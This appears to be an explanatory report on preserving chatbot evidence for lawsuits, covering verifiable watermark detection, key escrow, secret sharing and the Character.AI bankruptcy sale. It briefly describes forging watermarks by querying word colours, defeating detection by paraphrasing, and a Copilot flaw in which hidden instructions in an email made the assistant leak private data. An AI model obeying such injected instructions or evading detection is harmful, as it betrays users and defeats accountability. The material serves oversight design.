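After deletion, the provider can no longer prove what the chat contained, but the user might be able to. If the receipt included the salt, a user with an exact copy of the chat could hash the two together and show that the provider had once logged that chat. A user who deleted a chat about a dangerous dose and later fell ill could then recover the evidence from a copy saved on a laptop, even if the provider had erased everything.

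The surviving hashes could also have helped in the dispute over deleted ChatGPT conversations. They would have shown how many of the sampled chats had disappeared, but not whether those chats contained newspaper articles. To show that, OpenAI would have had to record a few facts about each chat separately, such as whether ChatGPT had fetched a live web page, and keep them after deleting the text. The publishers could then have checked their claim that the final sample under-represents chats containing newspaper articles, without reading anything users had erased.

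### Checking for a watermark without seeing the key

A provider can commit to a watermark key as well as to a log. Luan and colleagues' method, VOW, uses such a commitment to show that the provider ran a test with the right key. It also lets someone have a text tested without showing it to the provider. VOW is meant for organisations that want to check documents they already hold, such as a hospital that needs to know whether a chatbot wrote some of its patient leaflets.

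The method uses a green list, as in the earlier example of counting green words, but decides each word's colour separately. For each word, the software uses the secret key to turn the word and the two tokens before it into a number between 0 and 1. If the number is below one half, the word is green.

The procedure has five steps:

1. Before using the key, the provider signs and publishes a setup record. It contains a public key that matches the secret one, the exact statistical test and its threshold, and a declaration of which outputs the provider will mark.
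2. The hospital lists every different three-token combination in the leaflet. It disguises each one with its own random number and sends the disguised values to the provider.
3. The provider applies its secret key to the disguised values and returns the results, with a proof that it used the key in the setup record.
4. The hospital checks the proof, removes the disguise and works out which words are green.
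5. The hospital counts the green words and runs the test on its own computer.

The disguise works because the hospital can undo the effect of its random number after the provider has applied its secret key. In a small example, both sides keep only the remainder after dividing by 23. Suppose the combination corresponds to 3, the hospital's random number is 4 and the provider's secret key is 5. The hospital calculates 3⁴ and sends the remainder, 12. The provider calculates 12⁵ and returns the remainder, 18. The hospital raises 18 to the power of 3, which undoes its original power of 4, and gets 13. This is also the remainder of 3⁵, the value the hospital needs, and it was calculated without the provider seeing the 3 or the hospital seeing the 5.

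The provider's public key in this example is 9, the remainder when 2⁵ is divided by 23. The provider's proof shows that the same secret power turns 2 into 9 and 12 into 18, without revealing the power. Anyone could work out the power with numbers this small, but real keys are far too large to guess. One proof can cover all the words in a document.

The provider can refuse to answer, but it can't give a wrong answer that passes the hospital's checks, except with negligible probability. This improves on a detector that returns only a verdict, because a refusal would be visible and a judge could order the provider to respond.

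The hospital can keep the disguised values, the replies, the proof and its random numbers as a transcript. If someone later disputes the result, a reviewer who has the leaflet, the transcript and the setup record can repeat the whole calculation without the key or any help from the provider. The reviewer must see the leaflet, but the hospital chooses the reviewer.

### How well VOW works

Luan and colleagues tested VOW on text from Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model. A text with 200 different combinations needs at least 131 green ones to pass the test, which should happen by chance in fewer than 1 in 100,000 unmarked texts. They ran the detector on a million unmarked texts and got six false positives. The detector caught 93.6% of marked texts at 100 tokens and 99.4% at 200.

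The watermark made the text somewhat less fluent. Perplexity, which measures how poorly another model predicts the text, rose from 5.10 to 6.71. The generating model's scores fell from 81.1% to 78.0% on school mathematics problems and from 54.9% to 50.0% on programming problems. A weaker setting lowered perplexity to 6.23 and still allowed detection of 98.7% of the 200-token texts. With 32 texts in progress at once, the watermark also raised the average time per token from 33 to 80 milliseconds, a slowdown that a company with hundreds of millions of users would notice.

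Paraphrasing defeats VOW. When Luan and colleagues had either GPT-3.5 Turbo or the much newer GPT-5.6 Luna paraphrase the marked texts, VOW detected fewer than 10% of them, even with a threshold loose enough to flag 1% of unmarked texts. The other watermarks they tested weren't reliable after paraphrasing either. When 30% of the eligible words were instead replaced with synonyms, VOW still detected more than 85% of texts that were long enough.

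A correct negative result can also mislead. VOW proves whether a text contains the mark made with the published key, but not that the provider marked everything it promised to mark. A provider could leave one of its products unmarked, or mark it with a second key, and the detector would correctly report that the published key's mark was absent. To check, someone would have to collect answers from that product and test them. If 500 answers of 200 tokens each came from a model marked as strongly as the one in the experiment, about 497 should test positive. If only 300 did, the provider would need to explain the shortfall.

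A positive result can be forged. The hospital learns the colour of every word it asks about, so a forger could do the same and write a text one green word at a time. Luan and colleagues tried this with a local model that offered two candidates for each position. They picked the first green one, and all 1,000 of their forged texts passed. For a text with 300 combinations, the forgery took about 450 queries. The queries were disguised, so the provider couldn't see that someone was building a sentence, but it could see their number and timing. An honest test sends everything in one batch, while this forgery sent hundreds of single queries in a row, so the provider's query log might help a judge decide whether to believe a claim that a text was forged.

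Whoever chooses the text can also skew the outcome. An auditor who wants a negative result might submit only a short excerpt, and one who wants a positive result might try several setup records and report only the one that matched. In a lawsuit, both sides should agree on the document and the setup record before anyone runs the test.

### Detectors that need no help from the provider

VOW depends on the provider to answer queries. A publicly detectable watermark would remove that dependence by encoding a digital signature in the model's word choices, where anyone with the public key can read it. But a signature is long and has to survive almost intact. Luan and colleagues tested one such method, PDW, and found that it needed about 1,000 tokens, or roughly 750 words. It also raised perplexity to 1,885, which means the text was barely readable, and substituting synonyms or paraphrasing was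 enough to destroy the signature. They tested the original research code, so a commercial version might do better.

UPV uses one neural network to help mark text and a second, public network to detect the mark. It works on short texts and runs in about 8 milliseconds. But it wrongly flagged 1,748 of a million unmarked texts, and nothing guarantees that the public network matches the marking procedure the provider actually uses, so a provider could publish a poor detector.

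*DHMark* (Fu, Qian and colleagues, 2026) is designed to avoid the long signature. The provider signs a short message and puts it in a public register. Each word in the text counts as a vote on one of many yes-or-no equations derived from the message, so the text does not have to spell the message out. A checker counts the votes and looks for a registered message that fits, which can work even if some votes are wrong or missing. In tests with 30 prompts per configuration, the method recognised at least 29 of 30 marked texts (96.7%) after each of eight kinds of editing and reuse, and accepted no unmarked texts. With so few prompts, the tests could easily have missed a false-positive rate of several per cent, and a court would need a much lower rate.

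DHMark also has a forgery problem. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that if anyone can compute the votes, an outsider may be able to write text that fits a message the provider has already registered. The signature on the register would then show that the provider authorised the message, but not that its model wrote the text.

Zero-knowledge proofs let others check a watermark detector's result while the detector stays private. Such a proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. *PVMark* (Duan, Xiang and Zhang, 2025) breaks watermark detection into small operations, such as hashing a few tokens, comparing the result with a threshold and adding up the green words. Each operation is expressed as equations, and the provider proves that it knows a secret key for which all the equations hold. To reduce the computation, *PVMark* "folds" the checks on many parts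 of the text into a single check.

PVMark works with SynthID-Text as well as with green lists, so it could in principle suit Google or Anthropic better than VOW, which works only with green lists. PVMark replaces the usual random number generator with a hash function that is easier to prove things about, so the provider would first have to change how it marks text, and PVMark would not work on text marked before the change. *Robust and Secure Code Watermarking for Large Language Models via ML/Crypto Codesign* (2025) applies a similar idea to computer code, with a proof that anyone can verify without learning the hidden mark.

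| Method | Length of text needed | Who must see the text | Does the provider have to help? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOW | 100–200 tokens | The auditor and any later reviewer | Yes | Data transfer of about 13.5 times the text's size; slower generation |
| PDW | About 1,000 tokens | Only the person checking | No | Very poor text; about 0.6 seconds to check 500 tokens |
| UPV | Short | Only the person checking | No | Very slow generation; no way to set the false-positive rate |
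| PVMark | As for the watermark it checks | The provider and everyone who checks the proof | Yes | Extra computing for each proof |

Duan and colleagues considered a different dispute, in which a provider sues someone for copying its model and wants to prove that its watermark is present. When the provider is the defendant, it wants a negative result, and a proof that it ran the detector correctly with some secret key isn't enough. It could choose a key it had never used, find no watermark, and prove that result. The proof has to refer to a key that the provider committed to before the dispute, like the one in VOW's setup record.

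With that addition, a zero-knowledge proof might work better in a lawsuit than VOW. The user who sues over the dangerous dose has to show the printout to the provider anyway, so hiding it from the detector gains little. With a zero-knowledge proof, the provider also wouldn't have to answer word-by-word queries that could help a forger. VOW is more useful earlier, when a hospital or newspaper wants to test a confidential document without alerting the company it may accuse.

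## Third-party custody of keys and logs

VOW and PVMark both leave the watermark key with the provider, and a hash cannot restore a log that the provider has deleted. These methods therefore fail if the provider refuses to help, loses its records or goes out of business. Escrow is meant for such cases. The provider deposits a key or record with an independent custodian, who may use or release it only under conditions set in advance.

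### What a provider could deposit

| Deposit | What the custodian could establish without the provider | What a leak would cost | Who might hold it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watermark key | Whether a file carries the mark | Anyone could forge the mark or scan people's posts for it | Several custodians, each with a share |
| Working detector | The same, for as long as the software runs | The key, if someone can extract it | An accredited auditor or a regulator |
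| Hashes of logs | Whether a log is the original, and whether any are missing | Almost nothing, if the provider salted them | An industry body and a regulator, each with a full copy |
| The logs | What the system produced and how often; what the company knew, if flags and notes are included | Users' private conversations | A neutral expert appointed by a court |

To use a watermark key, the custodian also needs the detection software, its settings, and the dates on which the provider used each key.

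A working detector is more convenient, but a detector for a secret-key watermark normally contains the key. A revised version of *Watermarking Without Standards Is Not AI Governance* (Nemecek et al.) proposes letting accredited auditors run a limited number of tests on a detector that "never leaves vendor control". This protects the key, but it gives auditors access rather than custody, because the provider could still switch the detector off.

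Hashes are the easiest records to deposit. Ten billion of them take up 320 gigabytes, which fits on a laptop, and a provider can give the same set to several custodians at little risk.

Only the logs can show what a chatbot told people and how often, but they are also the most dangerous records to copy. A judge can reduce the danger by having a neutral expert hold only the sample in dispute. If an expert had copied the sample of 20 million ChatGPT logs on the day OpenAI drew it, OpenAI would not have had to replace missing logs.

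### How much has been proposed

Only one proposal found by early December 2026 uses the word "escrow" for AI records, and it is a blog post about hiring software. *The Evidence HR AI Vendors Must Preserve Before Trouble Starts* (2026) describes a customer who has a support agreement and a right to audit but no "evidence escrow". When the customer needs five files, the software company can't produce them together because later model updates have overwritten some records and others belong to the company that supplied the model.

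No published design appears to specify who would hold a chatbot provider's logs or watermark keys, what would trigger their release and who would pay. The closest rule already in use is in the EU Code of Practice, which requires signatories to hand discontinued detectors to regulators.

Research on investigating AI incidents mostly leaves the records with the company. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) proposes that developers store the complete inputs and outputs of every part of an agent, including its written reasoning, and share them with investigators on request. Developers would keep these logs for longer when an agent does risky work, such as handling someone's money. The paper gives the example of a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let hidden instructions in an email extract private data. The public notices explained what happened but omitted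 the details outsiders would need to work out why Copilot complied.

Ezell and colleagues acknowledge that developers have little incentive to share some of their findings. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) lists reliance on developers' voluntary cooperation as an open problem, along with proving that nobody altered AI evidence as it changed hands.

In *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*, Sokolov (2026) points out that investigators trust an aircraft's flight recorder because people outside the airline build, seal and open it. An AI agent's ordinary log is more like a logbook kept by the crew, even if the entries are signed.

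Sokolov proposes a security chip that measures which software and model a computer has loaded, then signs that measurement together with a hash of the agent's record. In a small test, the checking program detected when Sokolov changed the model's measurement, reused an old signature or substituted a false record. But the test used a software imitation of the chip and a stand-in value for the model. A real version could help show which model produced a disputed answer, though somebody would still have to store the answer, and everyone would have to trust the chip's maker.

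*Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) anchors agents' audit trails on a blockchain, a shared ledger that no single company controls. Anchoring normally publishes only hashes of the records, so a lost record could not be recovered from the blockchain.

### A detection key limited by topic

A provider might be more willing to deposit a key that works only on certain outputs. In the most developed design for this, by Huang and colleagues, the provider keeps a master key and can issue, for example, a medical key to a health regulator.

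To mark an answer, the model first writes a draft, and a classifier labels the draft's topic. The software combines the label with the master key to derive a secret for that topic, and the model rewrites the answer with a watermark based on that secret. The regulator's detector classifies the text the same way. The medical key can reproduce the secret and test for the mark if the topic is medicine, but it yields nothing useful if the topic is sport. A provider could instead give each combination of topics its own key, but with 50 yes-or-no labels it would need more than a quadrillion keys.

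| On text within its topic, the key's holder | On text outside its topic, the key's holder |
|---|---|
| Gets the same result as the provider's own detector | Can't tell marked text from unmarked text |
| Could edit the text repeatedly until the mark disappears | Can't use the key to remove the mark with small edits |
| Could probably forge the mark | Can't produce text that passes the provider's test, except by using its system |

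Huang and colleagues prove the limits in the right-hand column under standard cryptographic assumptions, but they don't claim similar protection within a key's own topic. The medical key can reproduce the secret that marks medical answers, so a thief could probably use it to fake a marked medical answer. Limiting a key reduces the damage from a leak, but the provider can still argue forgery in the cases the key was meant for.

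Their prototype isn't ready for use in court. They tested it on a small open model with five topics, and each key detected 86% to 98% of the outputs on its own topic. But the keys also flagged 14% to 33% of outputs on other topics, which the researchers attribute to the high false-positive rate of the code they used. The medical key flagged 86% of medical texts and about 27% of the others. If it also flags about 27% of unmarked texts, a positive result would only roughly triple the odds that a text is marked.

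The prototype also leaves the first 100 tokens unmarked, so a short answer about a dose would carry no watermark. The limits depend on the classifier's accuracy. If a provider chose one that often labelled medical answers as "lifestyle", those mislabelled answers would be out of the health regulator's reach.

### Splitting a secret between custodians

A provider can also split a key among several custodians so that it doesn't have to trust any one of them with the whole key. A method that the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979 divides the key into *n* shares. Any *t* shares are enough to rebuild the key, and fewer than *t* reveal nothing about it.

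Suppose the key is 7 and any two of three custodians should be able to recover it. The provider draws a line that starts at a height of 7 and rises by the same randomly chosen amount, say 3, at each step. It gives the first custodian the height after one step (10), the second the height after two (13) and the third the height after three (16). Any two custodians can draw the line through their points and follow it back to 7. A custodian with only one point can't, because a line through that point could start anywhere. To require three custodians, the provider uses a curve that takes three points to determine. Real systems use very large numbers and keep only remainders, so that a share gives no hint of the key's size.

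With five custodians and a threshold of three, a thief needs at least three shares. If each custodian has an independent 5% chance of being compromised, the chance that the key leaks is

10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.0012

That is about 1 in 860, compared with 1 in 20 for a single custodian. But custodians can also lose their shares or close down. The table assumes that each has a separate 5% chance of doing so.

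| Arrangement | Chance that the key leaks | Chance that nobody can rebuild it |
|---|---|---|
| One custodian | 5% | 5% |
| Any 2 of 5 | 2.3% | 0.003% |
| Any 3 of 5 | 0.12% | 0.12% |
| Any 4 of 5 | 0.003% | 2.3% |

All these figures depend on the custodians failing independently. Suppose the main risk is a break-in at a cloud storage company, and three of the five custodians keep their shares with the same one. One break-in would then expose three shares, and the chance of a leak would return to 5%, the same as with a single custodian. Even a 1% chance of a flaw in software that all five use would raise the chance of a leak to nearly ten times the formula's result.

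The threshold also offers little protection against collusion if the provider is the main customer of three custodians, or if one government can give orders to three of them. A sensible group might include a court officer, a university and an auditor in different countries, with no shared supplier.

Another problem is that whoever rebuilds the key then has all of it. For some watermarks, the custodians can run a test without rebuilding the key. In the small VOW example, which keeps only remainders after dividing by 23, the provider's key of 5 turned the hospital's 12 into 18. Suppose one custodian holds 2 and another holds 3, which add up to 5. One calculates 12² and gets 6, the other calculates 12³ and gets 3, and the hospital multiplies the two results to get 18, without either custodian learning the key. With Shamir's shares, any three of five custodians can do the same.

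SynthID-Text doesn't use this arithmetic, so splitting its test between custodians would probably require secure multi-party computation, a slower family of methods that lets several parties compute a result without showing each other their secrets. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) asks whether the same methods could let several organisations analyse user logs together.

### When the custodian should act

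Businesses have used escrow for software for decades. A hospital that depends on a small supplier may ask it to deposit its source code with an escrow company, which releases the code if the supplier becomes insolvent or stops maintaining the product. These agreements work best when the custodian can recognise the trigger without deciding who is right in a dispute. An agreement for AI records might use triggers like these:

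| Event | What the custodian does |
|---|---|
| Someone makes a formal complaint | Stops any scheduled deletion of the relevant records, but releases nothing |
| A judge or regulator orders a test | Runs the test and reports the score, but keeps the key |
| The provider can't produce a log whose hash it deposited | Reports the gap to the court |
| The provider closes a product | Keeps the detector and any search index working for a fixed period |
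| The provider becomes insolvent | Keeps the deposit out of the sale |
| Someone steals a key | Announces the date and stops accepting that key |

If OpenAI had made such an agreement for Sora, someone who found a damaging clip today could ask the custodian to search for it.

A provider can limit the damage from a stolen key by changing keys regularly. *PP-Mark* (2026), which proposes a publicly checkable watermark for images, recommends a separate key for each period and a public list of compromised keys. Checkers would reject every mark that depends on a listed key, including genuine marks, so a monthly key would put far less evidence at risk than a permanent one.

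Insolvency is hard to use as a trigger for releasing keys and logs, since American courts often won't enforce a contract term that takes effect only because a company has filed for bankruptcy. Bankruptcy law gives some protection to software customers who hold a licence to use the supplier's technology. A person harmed by a chatbot usually has no such licence, so a legislature or a judge would have to create similar protection for them.

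With cars, by contrast, the customer has the record. Most new American cars contain an event data recorder, which stores details such as speed and braking around a crash. Federal rules require the manufacturer to ensure that a tool for reading it is commercially available, and federal law treats the data as belonging to the car's owner or lessee. A crash investigator can therefore read the recorder with the owner's consent, even if the manufacturer won't help.

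A case against Tesla shows why a second copy matters. In 2019 a Tesla running Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, hit a parked vehicle in Florida, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and injuring her boyfriend. The Washington Post reported in 2025 that Tesla had said it didn't have key data from the crash. An expert hired by the plaintiffs then recovered data from the car's computer, which showed that the car had sent a record of the collision to Tesla's servers within minutes. Tesla found the record on its servers and said it had made a mistake and had not hidden anything. In August 2025 a jury ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million.

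The recovered data doesn't prove that Tesla lied, since a large company can lose track of a file. But without the car's computer, the plaintiffs would have had no way to correct the mistake. A chatbot's user has no comparable second copy of the risk scores and reviewers' notes.

### Character.AI's chats in bankruptcy

Character.AI, which lets people talk to invented characters, filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on October 12, 2026, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). Megan Garcia had sued the company in 2024 after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide. The two sides settled in October. But Jones (2026) notes in *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data* that nobody outside the company knows whether it still has the boy's chats or used them to train its models.

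Character.AI put its users' conversations up for sale along with the models. Constantin (2026), in *Character.AI 'promised users they would never sell' data, AGs say*, reports that the sale covered more than 21 million American accounts, including more than 2.1 million belonging to minors. It would also include users' profiles, IP addresses, and the risk scores Character.AI had assigned to users it flagged. A plaintiff would want much the same data to show what the chatbot said and what the company knew.

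A coalition that grew to 42 attorneys general objected. The standard sale contract contained none of the nine conditions that 39 states and the District of Columbia had set, according to Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*. The states said the first disclosed bidder for the chats, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, wouldn't have to follow Character.AI's privacy policy or honour requests to delete data. Delaware had registered that company on November 13, a day before Character.AI chose the company's bid as the auction's starting point.

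Smirks and Pangs won the auction for Character.AI's consumer platform with a bid of more than $32 million, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The sale still needs the court's approval. Character.AI says user data will move with the platform, except for the accounts and data of users under 18.

That exception is good for privacy but may be a problem for evidence, because the lawsuits over Character.AI have mostly concerned children. If the buyer doesn't take the children's chats, they stay with a company that is selling its business and has little reason to pay for storage. The attorneys general also asked the judge to exclude sensitive data and the models trained on it from the sale, and cited cases in which the Federal Trade Commission had made companies destroy such models. Destroying a model protects the children whose data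 it was trained on, but it also prevents experts from testing how the model would respond to a child.

A company that acquires chats in a bankruptcy sale usually leaves many of the old company's liabilities behind, so a future plaintiff may have to subpoena the buyer as a non-party. The buyer would also lack first-hand knowledge of the decisions behind a risk score, and the employees who made them may have left.

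An escrow order could separate custody of the records from their ownership by having a court-appointed custodian take a sealed, encrypted copy of the minors' chats, flags and reviewers' notes before the sale closed. Only the user, the user's family or a judge could ask to open an account's records, and the custodian would delete the records on a fixed date. That date might be many years away, because many states pause the deadline for a child's lawsuit until the child turns 18.

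The custodian should also take a copy of the company's training-data records. According to the states' filings, Character.AI told the proposed buyer that it had kept records of where each model's training data came from and which consents applied. Those records could help answer the question about Sewell Setzer's chats, and they probably contain much less private material than the chats.

The bankruptcy court has a privacy ombudsman, Lucy Thomson, but an ombudsman advises the judge about the sale of personal data and doesn't store it. If Character.AI had arranged escrow while solvent, the judge would at least have a custodian to turn to.

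### The lesson of the Clipper chip

The fears the attorneys general had about a buyer also apply to a custodian. A central archive of private chats would attract thieves, and governments would want to search it.

The United States had a similar argument after the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper chip in 1993. The chip would encrypt phone calls while the government kept a way to unlock them. An agency in the Commerce Department and another in the Treasury would each hold half of every chip's key and release it only for lawful wiretaps. Critics objected that both halves would belong to the same government. In 1994 the researcher Matt Blaze showed that users could get around the part of the system that gave investigators access, and the chip sold poorly. In 1997 eleven cryptographers and security experts warned that any large system for storing keys would be expensive, open to abuse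 by insiders and an attractive target.

The warning applies less to watermark keys and salted hashes than to Clipper keys, which could unlock private calls. A watermark key can't unlock anything, so stealing one would do less harm than exposing people's conversations. Stealing salted hashes would do almost no harm.

The critics' argument is very strong against a permanent archive of everybody's chats. Removing names would help only a little, because attackers have recovered sensitive information from pseudonymised data in research cited by *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026). Moving the chats to a custodian might also weaken their legal protection. Even if the Stored Communications Act covers chatbot companies, it may not cover a custodian that offers no service to the public, and a civil litigant could then try to subpoena the custodian instead.

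A narrower deposit avoids much of this. The custodian could receive logs only after a complaint or a court order, and only for the accounts or sample concerned. It could store them encrypted while five other organisations held shares of the key, so that neither a thief nor a government could read the chats by raiding one building. Publication could be limited as it is under American law on air crashes, which lets investigators listen to a cockpit voice recording but publish only the parts of the transcript they consider relevant.

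Testing for watermarks also creates private records. A custodian's query logs could reveal which texts a newspaper or hospital had found suspicious, so Nemecek and colleagues would require limits on the logs' use and retention as a condition of certification.

### Incomplete deposits

A custodian has only what the provider sends, so a dishonest provider could leave out its worst conversations or deposit a detector that performs better than the one it uses. Nemecek and colleagues compare this risk to the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which diesel cars passed the standard laboratory test for years until outsiders measured their emissions on the road.

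Software escrow has a milder form of the same problem, because a supplier may deposit code that is out of date or won't run. Escrow companies therefore offer to build the program from the deposit and check that it works. A custodian of AI records could run a similar check every month by sending the chatbot test requests from accounts the provider couldn't identify. The hash of each answer should be among those deposited, and the deposited detector should find a watermark in the answer.

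Such checks would catch a broken logging system or an unmarked product, but they would probably miss a provider deleting a few disastrous chats before the deposit. Escrow protects records from later loss much better than it prevents a provider from depositing false or incomplete ones.

### Who pays the custodian

If providers choose and pay their custodians, a custodian that reports too many gaps may lose customers. METR admitted that a similar worry had affected its report on OpenAI.

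Proposals for independent oversight don't fully solve this problem. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) suggests that governments authorise several private bodies to certify AI developers, with safeguards against a race to the bottom. Such a body could also act as a custodian. But developers would join voluntarily, in return for protection from liability when customers misuse their systems and cause harm. That protection could block some of the lawsuits in which victims need the records. Nemecek and colleagues would require the company that uses an AI system in a sensitive area, such as education, to pay for an accredited audit. The developer wouldn't have to pay, but a company would still be paying for its own inspection.

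A levy would be safer. Every large provider would pay into a common fund according to its number of users, and a regulator or court would assign custodians for fixed terms. A provider could complain about its custodian but couldn't dismiss it. The custodian would depend on the regulator instead of the provider, which is another reason to give the shares of a key to organisations that don't all answer to the same government.

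Large firms would still find escrow easier to afford. Storing text is rarely the main expense. Ten billion conversations of 10 kilobytes each come to 100 terabytes, which a cloud company might store for roughly $2,000 a month. Security, legal advice and audits cost far more, and much of that cost is the same for a small company as for a large one. A fixed cost of $500,000 a year would be 5% of revenue for a company with $10 million in revenue, but 0.001% for one with $50 billion.

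Nemecek and colleagues would base the heavier obligations on how a system is used, not the developer's size. A small company that offers a chatbot to children would therefore have to pay for an audit, while a larger company whose product summarises invoices might not. Lawmakers could apply the same principle to escrow by asking every provider to deposit hashes, which cost almost nothing, and requiring a detector or sealed logs only for products that are widely used or especially risky, both of which would have applied to Character.AI.
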